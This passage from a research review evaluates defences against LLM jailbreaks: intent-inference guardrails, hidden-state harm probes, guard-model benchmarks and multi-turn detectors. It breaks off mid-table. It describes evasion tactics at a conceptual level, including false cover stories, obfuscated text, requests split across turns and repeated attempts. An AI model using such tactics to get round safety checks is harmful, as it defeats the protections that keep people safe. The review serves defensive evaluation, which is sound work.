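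The low success rates are less reassuring. Only the two adapted versions of AutoDAN did clearly better than the original attack. Of the other four adapted attacks, three did worse than the originals and one did barely better. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the original attack, so a lower rate suggests that the search for a better one was poor. The published version of the attacker's matching step also omits α, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 instead of 0.25. If the experiment did the same, the attacks were optimised against a somewhat different defence.

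The attacker also targeted only the extraction. Chen and colleagues report no attacks meant to lower the refusal score itself, and no attacks on a model with stronger safety training. SENTINEL checks only the first 100 tokens of an answer, and the adaptive test doesn't cover harm that appears later.

The test also doesn't include intent manipulation. If a student claims to be a teacher locked out of her laptop, the request and the answer are both openly about getting into the laptop. Matching would probably keep those words and give little weight to the claim about being a teacher. An honest teacher and a lying student would then be treated the same, and both might be refused.

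### Separating the goal from its presentation

SENTINEL deletes words, whereas *InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the disguise from the model's hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed that an innocent context shifts a harmful prompt's representation towards those of harmless prompts, along the direction that other defences use to trigger refusals. InDe-LLM projects the prompt's representation into a "benign-invariant subspace", a restricted set of directions chosen so that the projection exposes harmful intent but leaves harmless inputs unaffected. If the model treats the result as harmful, InDe-LLM alters the hidden states to make it refuse.

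Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that InDe-LLM improves on other defences by 27.2% to 43.5% across three models and ten attacks, and that it also does well on unseen attacks. The number of attacks that still succeed can't be worked out from these relative figures, and the unseen attacks were not necessarily designed to defeat InDe-LLM.

A similar proposal, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), treats every prompt as a goal combined with a framing. A model that refuses a request can comply when the same goal is framed differently, much as people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* describes using contrasting pairs of prompts to learn to separate goal from framing in a model's activations.

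This works well for the school play, where the framing is irrelevant. But the "goal" here is the task the model carries out, and the user's reason for requesting that task may end up in the framing. For the locked-out teacher, the framing contains the only evidence of a legitimate purpose.

### Following the signal through the layers

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) studied how the harm signal changes from layer to layer. At each layer, they found the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, accounting for variation within each group, and projected the prompt's last hidden state onto it. The projection usually starts near zero and rises through the layers for harmful prompts, but stays low or fluctuates for harmless ones.

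HERALD summarises this curve with seven numbers, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the layer at which it first becomes high. A classifier with only 288 parameters then uses these numbers to label the prompt. The detector reuses computation that the model does anyway, so it adds almost no delay.

The table shows how much of its accuracy comes from the curve. F1 here is the average of the scores for the harmful and harmless labels.

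| Signal used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction at each layer | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.799 |
| Harm direction, last layer only | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Harm direction, full curve | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.893 |

Using the last layer alone is almost as accurate as using the whole curve. Random directions also work surprisingly well, so some of the accuracy probably comes from differences between the two groups of prompts that have little to do with harm.

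In Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests on a jailbreak benchmark, HERALD beat all four guard models only when it ran on OLMo2-7B, where it scored 0.984 and the best guard scored 0.969. On the other three language models, it scored between 0.921 and 0.958, behind two of the guards. Mohammad and Bayazıt nevertheless say that it beats all four guards whichever language model it runs on. The benchmark also shares a source with HERALD's training data. On the 412 prompts least like that data, HERALD's lead on OLMo2-7B shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9.

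They interpret the rising curve as intent becoming clear in the later layers, after the early ones have processed the wording. Their timing results fit this poorly. On Llama, the signal became high at around layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If the model had to process the disguise before detecting the intent, the signal should appear later for jailbreaks. The early signal may instead come from the recognisable style of jailbreak prompts.

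Mohammad and Bayazıt also tested whether the signal affects the model's behaviour. They took 200 jailbreaks that models normally refuse and removed the harm direction at the layer where the curve rose most steeply. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0% on Llama and from 93.0% to 58.5% on OLMo2. Removing the direction at an early or late layer had a much smaller effect. The signal therefore seems to contribute to refusals, although removing a random direction at the same middle layer would have been a useful control.

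HERALD has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreaks lowered its F1 on Llama from 0.863 to 0.815, but this padding was fixed, not adjusted to evade HERALD. Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that an attacker who knows the directions HERALD uses could write a prompt to avoid detection.

### Whether the signal is intent

All these directions depend on how someone sorted the training prompts. If the prompts labelled harmful also tend to be longer or more theatrical, the direction will partly reflect those traits. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, and concluded that they learn superficial patterns. HERALD generalises better, but its F1 on Llama still fell from 0.976 after its usual training to 0.849 when Mohammad and Bayazıt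 trained it on one dataset and tested it on HarmBench.

These methods, like any check inside a model, need access to its hidden states. Someone who runs a downloaded model has that access but can also switch off the monitor, so the monitor offers no protection against that person.

"Harmfulness signal" or "refusal signal" would be a more accurate name than "intent" for most of what these systems measure. A better test of intent would use prompts that keep the task fixed and change the purpose, like those Uppaal and colleagues built. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Mohammad and Bayazıt report such a test. Even a probe that passed it couldn't tell an honest teacher from a lying student who sent the same message in the same context, because the model's hidden states would be the same.

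## Tests on unfamiliar and deliberately disguised requests

Most results so far come from fixed tests, which a guardrail can pass for reasons that won't help it later. It may have trained on the same prompts or close copies. The prompts may contain words so alarming that the guardrail can block them without working out intent. Fixed prompts also don't change after being blocked, whereas a student who fails to get help with the teacher's laptop can try again with a better story.

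### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts look like professional requests, with 47 presented as research and 28 as company business. Many are also examples of intent manipulation, but the ten guards label prompts without stating an intent first, so the study doesn't test intent-based guardrails.

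Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the full set, at 85.3%. Young reports that it scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points.

The table shows the nine guards for which Young lists a gap. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, calculated from Young's totals. The shares are ranges because the totals don't determine how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right.

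| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap in points | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
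| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The two sets contain different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, which distorts the reported gaps. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are, so a guard that allows nearly everything scores much better on the public set even if it treats disguised requests no differently. LlamaGuard-3-8B, one such guard, caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the different mix. Qwen3Guard's drop, however, is just as large on harmful prompts alone.

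Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, which would put Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first. That seems a poor rule, because a guard that guessed at random would be equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9% of the harmful prompts correctly and allowed 12.5%, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on more than a third of them. In 11.1% of its replies, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

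Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may be harder, or their labels more debatable. In one of Young's examples, the user asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). An office manager might well ask that, and a guard is arguably right to allow it. Agreement among Young's annotators on the new prompts reached a kappa of 0.89. If they judged from the text alone, that is surprisingly high, since the AIMS annotators reached only 0.55 on difficult prompts.

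The guards did worst on the 28 business prompts. Across all the guards, 96.8% of verdicts were wrong, and the best guard caught only a quarter of the prompts. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate, but it shows a clear weakness.

### Alarming words and near-copies

Safety datasets contain many requests worded in ways that real users are unlikely to choose. A student who wants tomorrow's exam paper, for example, probably wouldn't ask for detailed instructions for stealing it without getting caught. In February 2026, *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audited two of the most widely used datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. It extracted the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases from the combined datasets and highlighted those with an obviously negative or sensitive meaning. "Steal" was among the most frequent words, and "commit identity theft" and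 "without getting caught" were among the most frequent three-word phrases.

These counts don't show what share of the requests contain an alarming phrase, but the evidence on duplicates is more precise. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of requests within a dataset and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a chosen threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicated, and at 0.99 more than 11% were.

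At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench was duplicated, compared with about 6% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. For HarmBench, it was 16%, compared with 3.5% for its own GSM8K sample. Some of the difference may come from format, since short commands tend to resemble one another more than maths word problems do. Still, a guard that learns to recognise one request gets credit for its near-copies too, so a margin of error that treats AdvBench's 520 requests as independent trials will be too narrow.

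Golchin and Wetter also found that models that looked safe on these datasets gave harmful answers far more often once the alarming wording was removed. This matters for several results on intent-based guardrails. SENTINEL's main tests used requests from HarmBench, which also accounted for more than half of the gain that DT-Guard's intent labels brought on prompts.

### Obfuscated text and overlapping data

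Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (September 2026) compared thirty-five guards on nineteen groups of benchmarks in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They built four of the guards, including HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and assembled three of the benchmark groups. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third overall and fifth on the sixteen public groups.

One test obfuscates Russian requests, for example by adding symbols, changing capitalization at random or writing Russian words in Latin letters. The apparent goal stays the same, so this tests whether a guard can find a hidden request, not whether it can detect a false purpose. The table shows some results before and after obfuscation.

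| Guard model | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5 → 13% | 2 → 13% | 0.88 → 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 → 15% | 3 → 5% | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10 → 21% | 3 → 3% | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 12 → 31% | 3 → 5% | 0.78 → 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38 → 16% | 7 → 24% | 0.49 → 0.78 |

Qwen3Guard missed nearly twice as many harmful requests after obfuscation, yet its F1 rose, again because of the mix of prompts. The original set has 345 harmful requests and 4,234 harmless ones, while the obfuscated set has 2,756 and 3,599. When harmful requests are more common, the same rate of false alarms lowers precision less. Llama Guard 4 caught more harmful requests after obfuscation but also flagged far more harmless ones, so it may just be more likely to flag garbled text, harmful or not.

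HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed harmful requests most often when they were rewritten informally, which is also the change closest to what an ordinary user might do. The guard hadn't trained on this kind of rewriting, and it missed 30.7% of the rewritten requests, compared with about 4% of the originals.

Oblakov and colleagues also searched HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data for test prompts. They found matches for at least 27.1% of a Russian set of prompts that try to override a developer's instructions, 21.3% of the AEGIS 2.0 prompts, 10.0% of a jailbreak set and 3.2% of ToxicChat.

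Removing the overlapping prompts from the tests made little difference. The largest change was on the jailbreak set, where recall fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. So verbatim overlap probably can't explain a drop as large as Qwen3Guard's on Young's new prompts, although the two guards had different training data. However, the search compares words within one language, so it can't detect translated copies. The English version of the Russian override set contains the same prompts in translation, but the search found only 0.07% overlap.

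A stronger test uses data that played no part in development. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues and ran the finished HiveTraceGuard-Pro on them once. It missed 9.0% of the attacks, which is about as good as before. But it flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used during development. Many of these replies continued a role-play without harmful content. A test made up only of attacks, as Young's new prompts nearly are, would not have revealed this problem.

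*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes another way to avoid overlap, which is to use a deployed system's own traffic to build test sets for newly observed threats. None of the guards evaluated had seen the resulting prompts.

### What the test counts as harmful

Rankings also depend on what a benchmark counts as harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts. About 85% of the prompts, including all the safe ones, come from a collection of naturally occurring text that an automated toxicity score divides into safe and unsafe.

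OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard averaged an F1 of 0.865 on three of the benchmarks that Ferrao and colleagues used. On the benchmarks discussed here, the 20-billion-parameter version scored only 0.380, because it caught just 24.9% of the prompts labelled unsafe. The gap is so large that the two sets of benchmarks must be measuring rather different things.

Llama Guard missed 18.9% of explicit harm but 83.0% of implicit harm, and Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords. That explanation doesn't fit the published figures well, because the implicit group seems to include profanity, which a keyword filter should catch easily, and Llama Guard missed 87.9% of it. Llama Guard's policy may not treat profanity as a safety risk. Either way, the benchmark is better evidence of how guards handle offensive text than of how well they infer a user's goal.

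### What a convincing adaptive test needs

Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* that attackers could evade intent-aware defences by disguising the goal of a harmful request. Researchers need to test a particular guardrail against such attackers to find out how vulnerable it is.

These tests first have to specify what the attacker knows. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) does this clearly for a fixed test. Its attacker can only send queries, doesn't know which defence is in place and uses prompts that are already public. The argument for this design is that a defence that fails against standard attacks can't be credited with strength against adaptive ones. But a defence that stops standard attacks may still fail against someone who studies it. In an adaptive test of an intent-based guardrail, the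 attacker should at least know that the guardrail looks for a goal. A stricter test would also show the attacker which goal the guardrail inferred each time.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than this calculation predicts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests without any disguise. A Qwen model acting as judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

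Uppaal and colleagues found that models often answer some wordings of a request safely and others unsafely, so rewording a request gives an attacker more chances to get an unsafe answer.

*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that attacks tested with the same datasets and judges can still have unequal resources. Nguyen and colleagues found that this can matter a lot when they compared two attacks on Vicuna. Repeated rewriting beat a fictional scenario by 32 points when rewriting was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the scenario only one. When both were limited to five answers, rewriting trailed by 50 points, although the researchers had also changed how the rewriting search worked.

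A test also needs a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues tried attacks in languages that are rare in training data. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of them as successful, but the Qwen judge, which followed the scoring instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT, counted only 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers had merely translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT score is

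z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75 and counts, while one rated 5 for convincingness and 1 for specificity scores 0.5 and doesn't.

Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to show which judge was right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels, and StrongREJECT was one of the two that matched them most consistently. For intent manipulation, the judge also needs information about the attacker's real goal. If a student poses as a teacher and gets instructions for getting into a locked laptop, the attack has succeeded, even though the same instructions would be a good answer to a real teacher.

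A fair comparison of guards holds over-refusal constant. Researchers can adjust each guard until it flags the same share of harmless requests and then compare how many attacks get through. Otherwise, a guard's rank can depend on how its labels are counted, as it does in Harsh and colleagues' results. Qwen Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". Counting "controversial" as unsafe gives it a recall of 84.0% and first place among the 14 guards, while counting it as safe gives 46.8% and tenth place.

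By the published recall and precision figures, Qwen Guard flags about 46% of harmless prompts under the first rule and 7% under the second. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flags about 7% but catches only 24.9% of the unsafe prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, Qwen Guard catches nearly twice as many unsafe prompts, a difference neither ranking shows. Tests of intent manipulation should include harmless requests in which the attackers' stories are true. Otherwise, a guardrail could score well by refusing, for example, everyone who claims to be a locked-out teacher.

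None of the intent-based defences described so far meets all these conditions. The main tests of IntentionReasoner, SRD-GUARD, DT-Guard, HERALD and the guards trained on AIMS used fixed prompts. The original tests of Intention Analysis did too, and it did much worse when other researchers attacked it with requests rewritten in response to its answers. SENTINEL faced an attacker with full knowledge, but only on one model and only against its extraction step.

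Intent-FT comes closest to testing whether a guardrail holds when intent is disguised. Some of its attackers adapted to the defended model, GPT-4.1 judged how harmful the answers were, and on two models the protection didn't increase over-refusal. But the attacks were general jailbreak methods, which may not produce a convincing false purpose. The harmless questions came from XSTest, which doesn't test whether a model would help a teacher who really is locked out.

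## Intent spread over a conversation

Most of the tests so far gave a guardrail one prompt at a time. In a real chat, a student could send these messages one by one:

1. "When do teachers usually finish writing an exam?"
2. "Where do schools keep the papers until the day?"
3. "When is a staff room most likely to be empty?"
4. "How long does a laptop stay unlocked after someone walks away?"

A guardrail that checks one message at a time has little reason to block any of the four questions. Together they suggest that the student wants to see the exam paper early, although a new exams officer writing a security policy might ask the same things. Other messages are unclear without the rest of the conversation. If the student then writes "Tell me more about the second one", the subject is in the model's last answer, and a filter that checks only the new message will miss it.

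Reading the whole conversation helps, but it takes more computation. If a guard rereads everything after each exchange, then over ten exchanges of equal length it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 exchanges' worth of text instead of 10. It can avoid some of this work by storing intermediate results.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. The guard can wrongly flag each new message, and one sensitive question remains in the context it reads for every later check. A guard that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, independently of one another, would flag about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations at least once.

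### Single-message detectors in dialogue

In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained nine small classifiers on different collections of single prompts and averaged their scores. Without further training, they tested the classifiers on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. The best F1 was 0.704, reached when all nine classifiers read each conversation as one text cut off at 512 tokens. This version missed 15.5% of attacks and flagged 50.8% of harmless conversations.

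Based on the published error rates, a detector that flags every conversation would score about 0.65, so 0.704 is only a small improvement. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless texts allowed, is more informative because such a detector always scores 0.5. The conversation figures below come from the published error rates.

| Detector | Single prompts | Whole conversations |
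|---|---|---|
| Five of the nine classifiers | 0.675 | 0.573 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.751 | 0.533 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.692 | 0.526 |
| ToxicDetector | 0.587 | 0.724 |

The first three detectors did little better than chance on conversations. ToxicDetector improved, so not all detectors transfer poorly. The two test sets may also differ in difficulty. Checking each message separately and flagging the conversation if any message looked harmful raised the five classifiers' false-alarm rate from 74.8% to 89.4%.

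*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that computes the model's gradient for a prompt followed by a cooperative opening such as "Sure", then compares it with the typical gradient for harmful prompts. The test used 537 human-written attacks spread over several messages and measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation.

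With three messages at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, ROC-AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were written by a language model, but 0.76 when they were real. A cutoff chosen on the model-written conversations flagged 8.7% of them and 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text, so some flags were correct, but a service that blocked nine in ten conversations would be unusable.

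On Llama, this detector did worse with the whole conversation history (ROC-AUC 0.74) than with single messages (0.81). Sheta and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless text diluting the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly better with the whole history (0.59 versus 0.56), but both scores are not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The detector failed on 149 successful attacks that an automated method had built up gradually. Its ROC-AUC was 0.50 on single messages, no better than chance. On the whole history it was 0.32, meaning the detector tended to rate the attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversations. It read only the user's messages, while the harmful content in these attacks typically appeared in the model's answers.

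### Intent as a hidden variable

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, treat the user's goal as a hidden variable z that the system has to infer from the conversation. Here z is a piece of text, such as "the user wants to see tomorrow's exam paper". If s is the conversation so far and a is a possible reply, the probability of that reply is

π(a | s) = Σ_z π^R(a | s, z) × π^I(z | s)

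The term π^I(z | s) is the probability that the system adopts goal z, and π^R(a | s, z) is the probability that it gives reply a if it has adopted that goal. Suppose it adopts an innocent goal 70% of the time and then always answers, and adopts a cheating goal 30% of the time and then always refuses. It will answer 70% of the time.

No system can add up every possible description of a goal, so Belaire and colleagues use a sample:

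1. A language model writes five hypotheses about the user's goal.
2. A critic, a small trained component attached to a language model, gives each hypothesis a score Q(s, z).
3. The system picks one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to e^Q.
4. The language model writes several replies based on that hypothesis, and a second critic scores them. The system picks one in the same way.

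If the system had only two hypotheses, that the student is curious about school security (scored 1.2) and that the student wants the paper (scored 1.8), it would pick the second about 65% of the time. A user who repeated the same conversation could therefore get a different reply.

The score also isn't an estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true. It estimates the total reward the system can expect if it acts on that hypothesis, so a false but useful hypothesis can win. The critic learns from

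Q(s, z) = r(s, z) + γ × E[Q(s′, z′)]

where r is the reward for the current turn, s′ and z′ are the next state of the conversation and the next hypothesis, and γ, set to 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. The reward is 1 if a guard model rates the reply safe, plus 1 if the user is honest and another model judges that the reply meets the request.

| Reply | Honest user | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
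| Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Useful reply that the guard model rates safe | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful reply that the guard model rates unsafe | not applicable | 0 |

When an attacker asks an innocent-looking question, the system gets the same immediate reward whether it refuses or answers in full, so it can learn to withhold the answer only through what happens in later turns.

Belaire and colleagues add a "regret" critic to prepare for the worst case:

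δ(s, z) = r(s, z) − r_min(s) + γ × E[δ(s′, z′)]

Here r_min is the lowest reward among the five hypotheses. The combined score is βQ − (1 − β)δ, and β = 0.2 worked best. If B is the expected discounted total of the r_min values, then δ = Q − B, and with β = 0.2 the combined score becomes −0.6Q + 0.8B. This favours hypotheses with a good worst case but penalises them for a high expected reward, which doesn't seem to be the aim. The sign may be a misprint, or the experiments may have used a different formula.

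They also prove that, for any number of samples, choosing the hypothesis with the highest score gives an average score at least as high as choosing one at random. This guarantee covers only the critic's own score and doesn't show that the critic judges users correctly.

### Results with simulated users

A language model played the users in training and testing. It received a harmful or harmless request from an existing dataset as its goal and worked towards it over several turns. The table gives the share of attacks the defence failed to stop, followed by the share of harmless requests the system failed to fulfil. The second figure includes wrong answers as well as refusals, so it measures more than over-refusal.

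| System | Medical questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, adversarial training | 35.0 / 20.0% | 70.0 / 35.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, ordinary critic | 43.9 / 2.5% | 39.5 / 1.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, regret critic added | 37.5 / 5.0% | 31.0 / 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no defence | 54.1 / 1.0% | 51.7 / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 50.0 / 0.6% | 49.2 / 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, regret critic added | 24.5 / 3.8% | 28.7 / 1.5% |

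The GPT-5.4-mini results are the most useful because they include the same model without a defence. The critics, which ran on the much smaller Zephyr, roughly halved the attack success rate with little harm to honest users. Ordinary reasoning barely reduced it. Testing a version that wrote five hypotheses and picked one without a critic would show how much of the gain comes from the critics' scoring.

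The simulated users adjusted to the replies but weren't designed to exploit the critic. In the medical tests, they were also instructed to build up to the target request and then make it in full. That final message could reveal the goal by itself, so these tests don't show that the system can infer a goal that isn't stated in any single message.

Training the critics took about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Belaire and colleagues don't report response times, but by default the system generates five hypotheses and five candidate replies for every reply it sends.

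### Judging the history, the request and the answer

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no training. It prompts a language model to rate the risk of the current request from 1 to 5, and to judge whether the conversation history shows malicious intent and whether the model's previous answer could help someone cause harm. The last check runs after the user has received the answer, so it can only affect later turns.

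If R is the rating of the current request, the risk score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βA²)

H is zero if the history looks safe and a fixed positive number if it doesn't. A works the same way for the answer. The weights α and β control how much H and A contribute. History counts most when the current request looks innocent and not at all when R is 5.

Suppose the question about unlocked laptops has a rating of 2. With a clean history, F is 2 and the model answers normally. If the earlier messages and answers bring the square root to 2.4, F is 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8. The system refuses when F is above 3.5 and answers more cautiously when F is between 2 and 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

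The score also rises if it hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns. Ma and colleagues describe this as a response to increasing risk, but their published condition is also met when the score stays the same, so three equally harmless messages in a row would raise it.

The table shows results on HarmBench requests for two attacks that adapt to the model's answers. One uses several models to plan the conversation together, and the other searches a tree of possible conversations. PROACT and SAGE are single-message defences that the researchers applied at every turn.

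| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, planned / tree attack | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, planned / tree attack | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 84.3% | 9.6% | 86.7 / 84.7% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 63.5 / 2.6% | 19.7% | 47.4 / 2.4% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 86.2 / 4.9% | 61.2% | 17.5 / 6.7% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 4.0 / 2.1% | 12.4% | 1.6 / 0.6% | 18.8% |

The single-message defences nearly stopped the tree attack, so stopping an attack spread over several turns doesn't always require a defence that reads the history. They were much less effective against the planned attack. When Ma and colleagues removed the history check from THRD, the planned attack's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. With the answer check removed as well, it was 33.3%, still far below the 86.7% with no defence.

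This is better evidence for reading the history than the finding that THRD first refused more than 70% of planned attacks at the second turn or later, because a later message may have been more openly harmful. The order of the messages seems to matter little. Shuffling the history raised the success rate of the tree attack from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama, in a test with only 100 harmful requests.

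The protection is slow, with checks taking about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on a single consumer GPU, most of it spent on the history check. The over-refusal figures come from single XSTest questions, so they don't measure how often a long harmless conversation triggers the penalty for a steady score or the permanent refusal.

### Telling a model to consider the history

Developers can also instruct a model, without further training, to consider the whole conversation before it answers. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRACE* as a baseline for their trained defence. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to work out what the user was ultimately trying to achieve and to decline if the conversation was heading towards harm. They also added a safety reminder to every user message.

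Their trained model, TRACE, writes an assessment before each answer. In it, the model lists signs of manipulation, rates an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation from 1 to 10, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. For the student's four questions, it would have to consider both the possibility that an exams officer is asking and the possibility that a student is trying to cheat.

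Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the training conversations. After supervised training, reinforcement learning rewarded correct risk scores, correctly identified signs of manipulation and answers that suited the labelled action. The penalty for underestimating the risk by one point was twice the penalty for overestimating it by one.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, average of seven methods | Harmless requests not fully answered |
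|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 7.0% |
| History-aware instructions | 44.0% | 38.9% |
| TRACE, supervised training only | 29.0% | 9.9% |
| TRACE, full training | 14.5% | 6.7% |

The instructions helped but made the model much less useful, as safety reminders seem to do in Intention Analysis. They also worked better against some attacks than others, cutting one attack's success rate from 45.0% to 11.7% but the planned attack's only from 90.8% to 71.7%. TRACE reduced the planned attack's success rate to 20.8%, which is well above THRD's 1.6% on Llama-3-8B, but the models, judges and attack settings differ.

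Training used five of the seven attack methods. On the other two, TRACE cut the attack success rate from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%, so it learned more than the style of the attacks used in training. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same conversations without the written assessment, so it can't show how much the reasoning about intent contributes.

The instructions give the model more text to read but don't require a separate assessment. TRACE generates an average of 251 extra tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, 348 for harmless requests that sound sensitive, and 521 during attacks. Miah and colleagues don't convert these figures into response times. Like Ma and colleagues, they measured over-refusal on single prompts, although their training data included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

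A longer history can expose contradictions in a false story, but it can't show that a consistent story is true. TRACE treats a claim of professional authority as a sign of manipulation when the user relies on it to get past a safeguard. A teacher who truthfully explains why she needs to get into a locked laptop could therefore look more suspicious than if she had given no reason. A guardrail that reads the full conversation can also miss a request split across several sessions or accounts.

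## What can be proved about filters that judge intent

If a user's false story is consistent, the text contains nothing for a guardrail to detect, however thorough its analysis. A short argument from probability theory shows that this limits every filter whose only input is text.

### The total variation bound

Suppose malicious users send each possible prompt with some probability, and honest users with another. Call these two distributions M and B. A filter flags some set A of prompts. Its detection rate is M(A), the chance that a malicious user's prompt falls in A, and its false-alarm rate is B(A). The total variation distance between M and B is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set of prompts:

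TV(M, B) = max over all sets A of |M(A) − B(A)|

The filter's own set is one of the sets in that maximum, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(M, B)

The distance is 0 if the two groups send every prompt with the same probability, and 1 if they never send the same prompt. A filter reaches the bound by flagging exactly the prompts that malicious users are more likely than the other group to send. Adding randomness can't beat the bound, because a randomised filter only averages the results of filters that obey it.

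*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same inequality for telling machine-written text from human writing. The mathematics doesn't depend on who the two groups are, so the inequality also applies to telling honest users from malicious ones. It applies to human readers too, whether or not they agree on what a prompt is for.

### When malicious users adapt

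Suppose a filter can only tell suspicious-looking prompts from ordinary-looking ones, and it flags every suspicious-looking one. At first, 1% of honest users' prompts and 80% of malicious users' prompts look suspicious. Malicious users then learn to word their prompts less suspiciously, and their share drops to 5%. The service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Before adapting | After adapting |
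|---|---|---|
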